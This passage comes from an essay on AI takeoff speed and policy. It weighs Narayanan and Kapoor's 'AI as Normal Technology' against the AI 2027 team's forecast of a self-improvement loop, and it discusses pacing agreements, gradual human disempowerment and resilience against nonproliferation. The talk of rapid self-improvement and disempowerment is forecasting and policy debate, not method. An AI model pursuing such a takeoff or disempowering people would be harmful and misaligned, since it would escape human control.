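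A slow takeoff might make a pacing agreement easier to sign, because a limit on the rate of progress would barely restrict companies that weren't going to exceed it. A sceptic who expects AI to improve steadily could accept a ban on, say, tripling that pace. Rivals would also gain less by cheating for a few months. But companies and governments would have less reason to pay for the inspections that make an agreement work, and they might let the inspections lapse before they were needed.

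Neither measure would do much about gradual disempowerment. A pause delays the day when companies no longer need workers, but people could reach that day just as unprepared. Preventing disempowerment requires decisions about taxes, ownership and voting rights, which a country could start making now.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest account of a slow takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool people can keep control of and expect its largest effects to take decades. They still consider it important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

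Their argument about speed separates three stages that move at different rates. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products. People and organisations then adopt the products and change how they work. A new method can't transform the economy until the products have been built and widely adopted, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go.

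Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They expect people to remain in charge even when AI is far more advanced, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling it. They expect harms such as inequality, similar to those of earlier technologies. They describe this as a median forecast and a worldview, and don't try to answer every opposing argument.

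For policy, they recommend resilience, which means strengthening many parts of society so that no single failure becomes a catastrophe. They contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI in a few hands. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the same institute, they call nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone steals or copies the model, the protection is gone. Downes's summary of the essay lists the features that make an intervention extraordinary in their sense: it tends to restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses the normal processes of government.

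Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice. A government can regulate five laboratories much more easily than it can persuade thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies to improve their defences. They blame slow federal government for the lack of investment so far. They also warn that if politicians don't invest heavily in resilience, they may have to resort to extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

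*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, forecasts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and come out of it so capable that most of Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about its limits will no longer apply. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, suggests that people like the original essay mainly because they want it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but frightening forecasts have their own appeal, and a forecast's appeal isn't evidence that it is right.

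The AI Futures Project is right to attack this point. AI research could speed up while the rest of the economy changes slowly, as Aschenbrenner's reply to the economists implies, and METR's assessment suggests that this has begun at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption can therefore be correct without ruling out a takeoff inside a few companies. To rule that out, they need their separate claim that superintelligence is incoherent, or good evidence that the loop is too weak to cause a takeoff.

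The advances of 2026 have not changed Narayanan and Kapoor's basic position. In *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show released on 9 October 2026, Narayanan argued that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that their history can serve as a guide. This is consistent with how he and Kapoor responded when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that the disappointment had won them new readers, and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product update changed their view of AI's whole future.

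Narayanan and Kapoor are right that one disappointing model proved little, and by the same standard one brilliant mathematical proof is weak evidence against them. But their forecast covers decades, so it could take years to fail, and 2026 brought much more than one proof. Sales are a better test of adoption than mathematics is. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which is extremely fast for a normal technology, although many of its customers were buying help with one kind of work, programming. If hospitals, courts and factories reorganised around AI as quickly as software companies have, Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits would be wrong even without an intelligence explosion.
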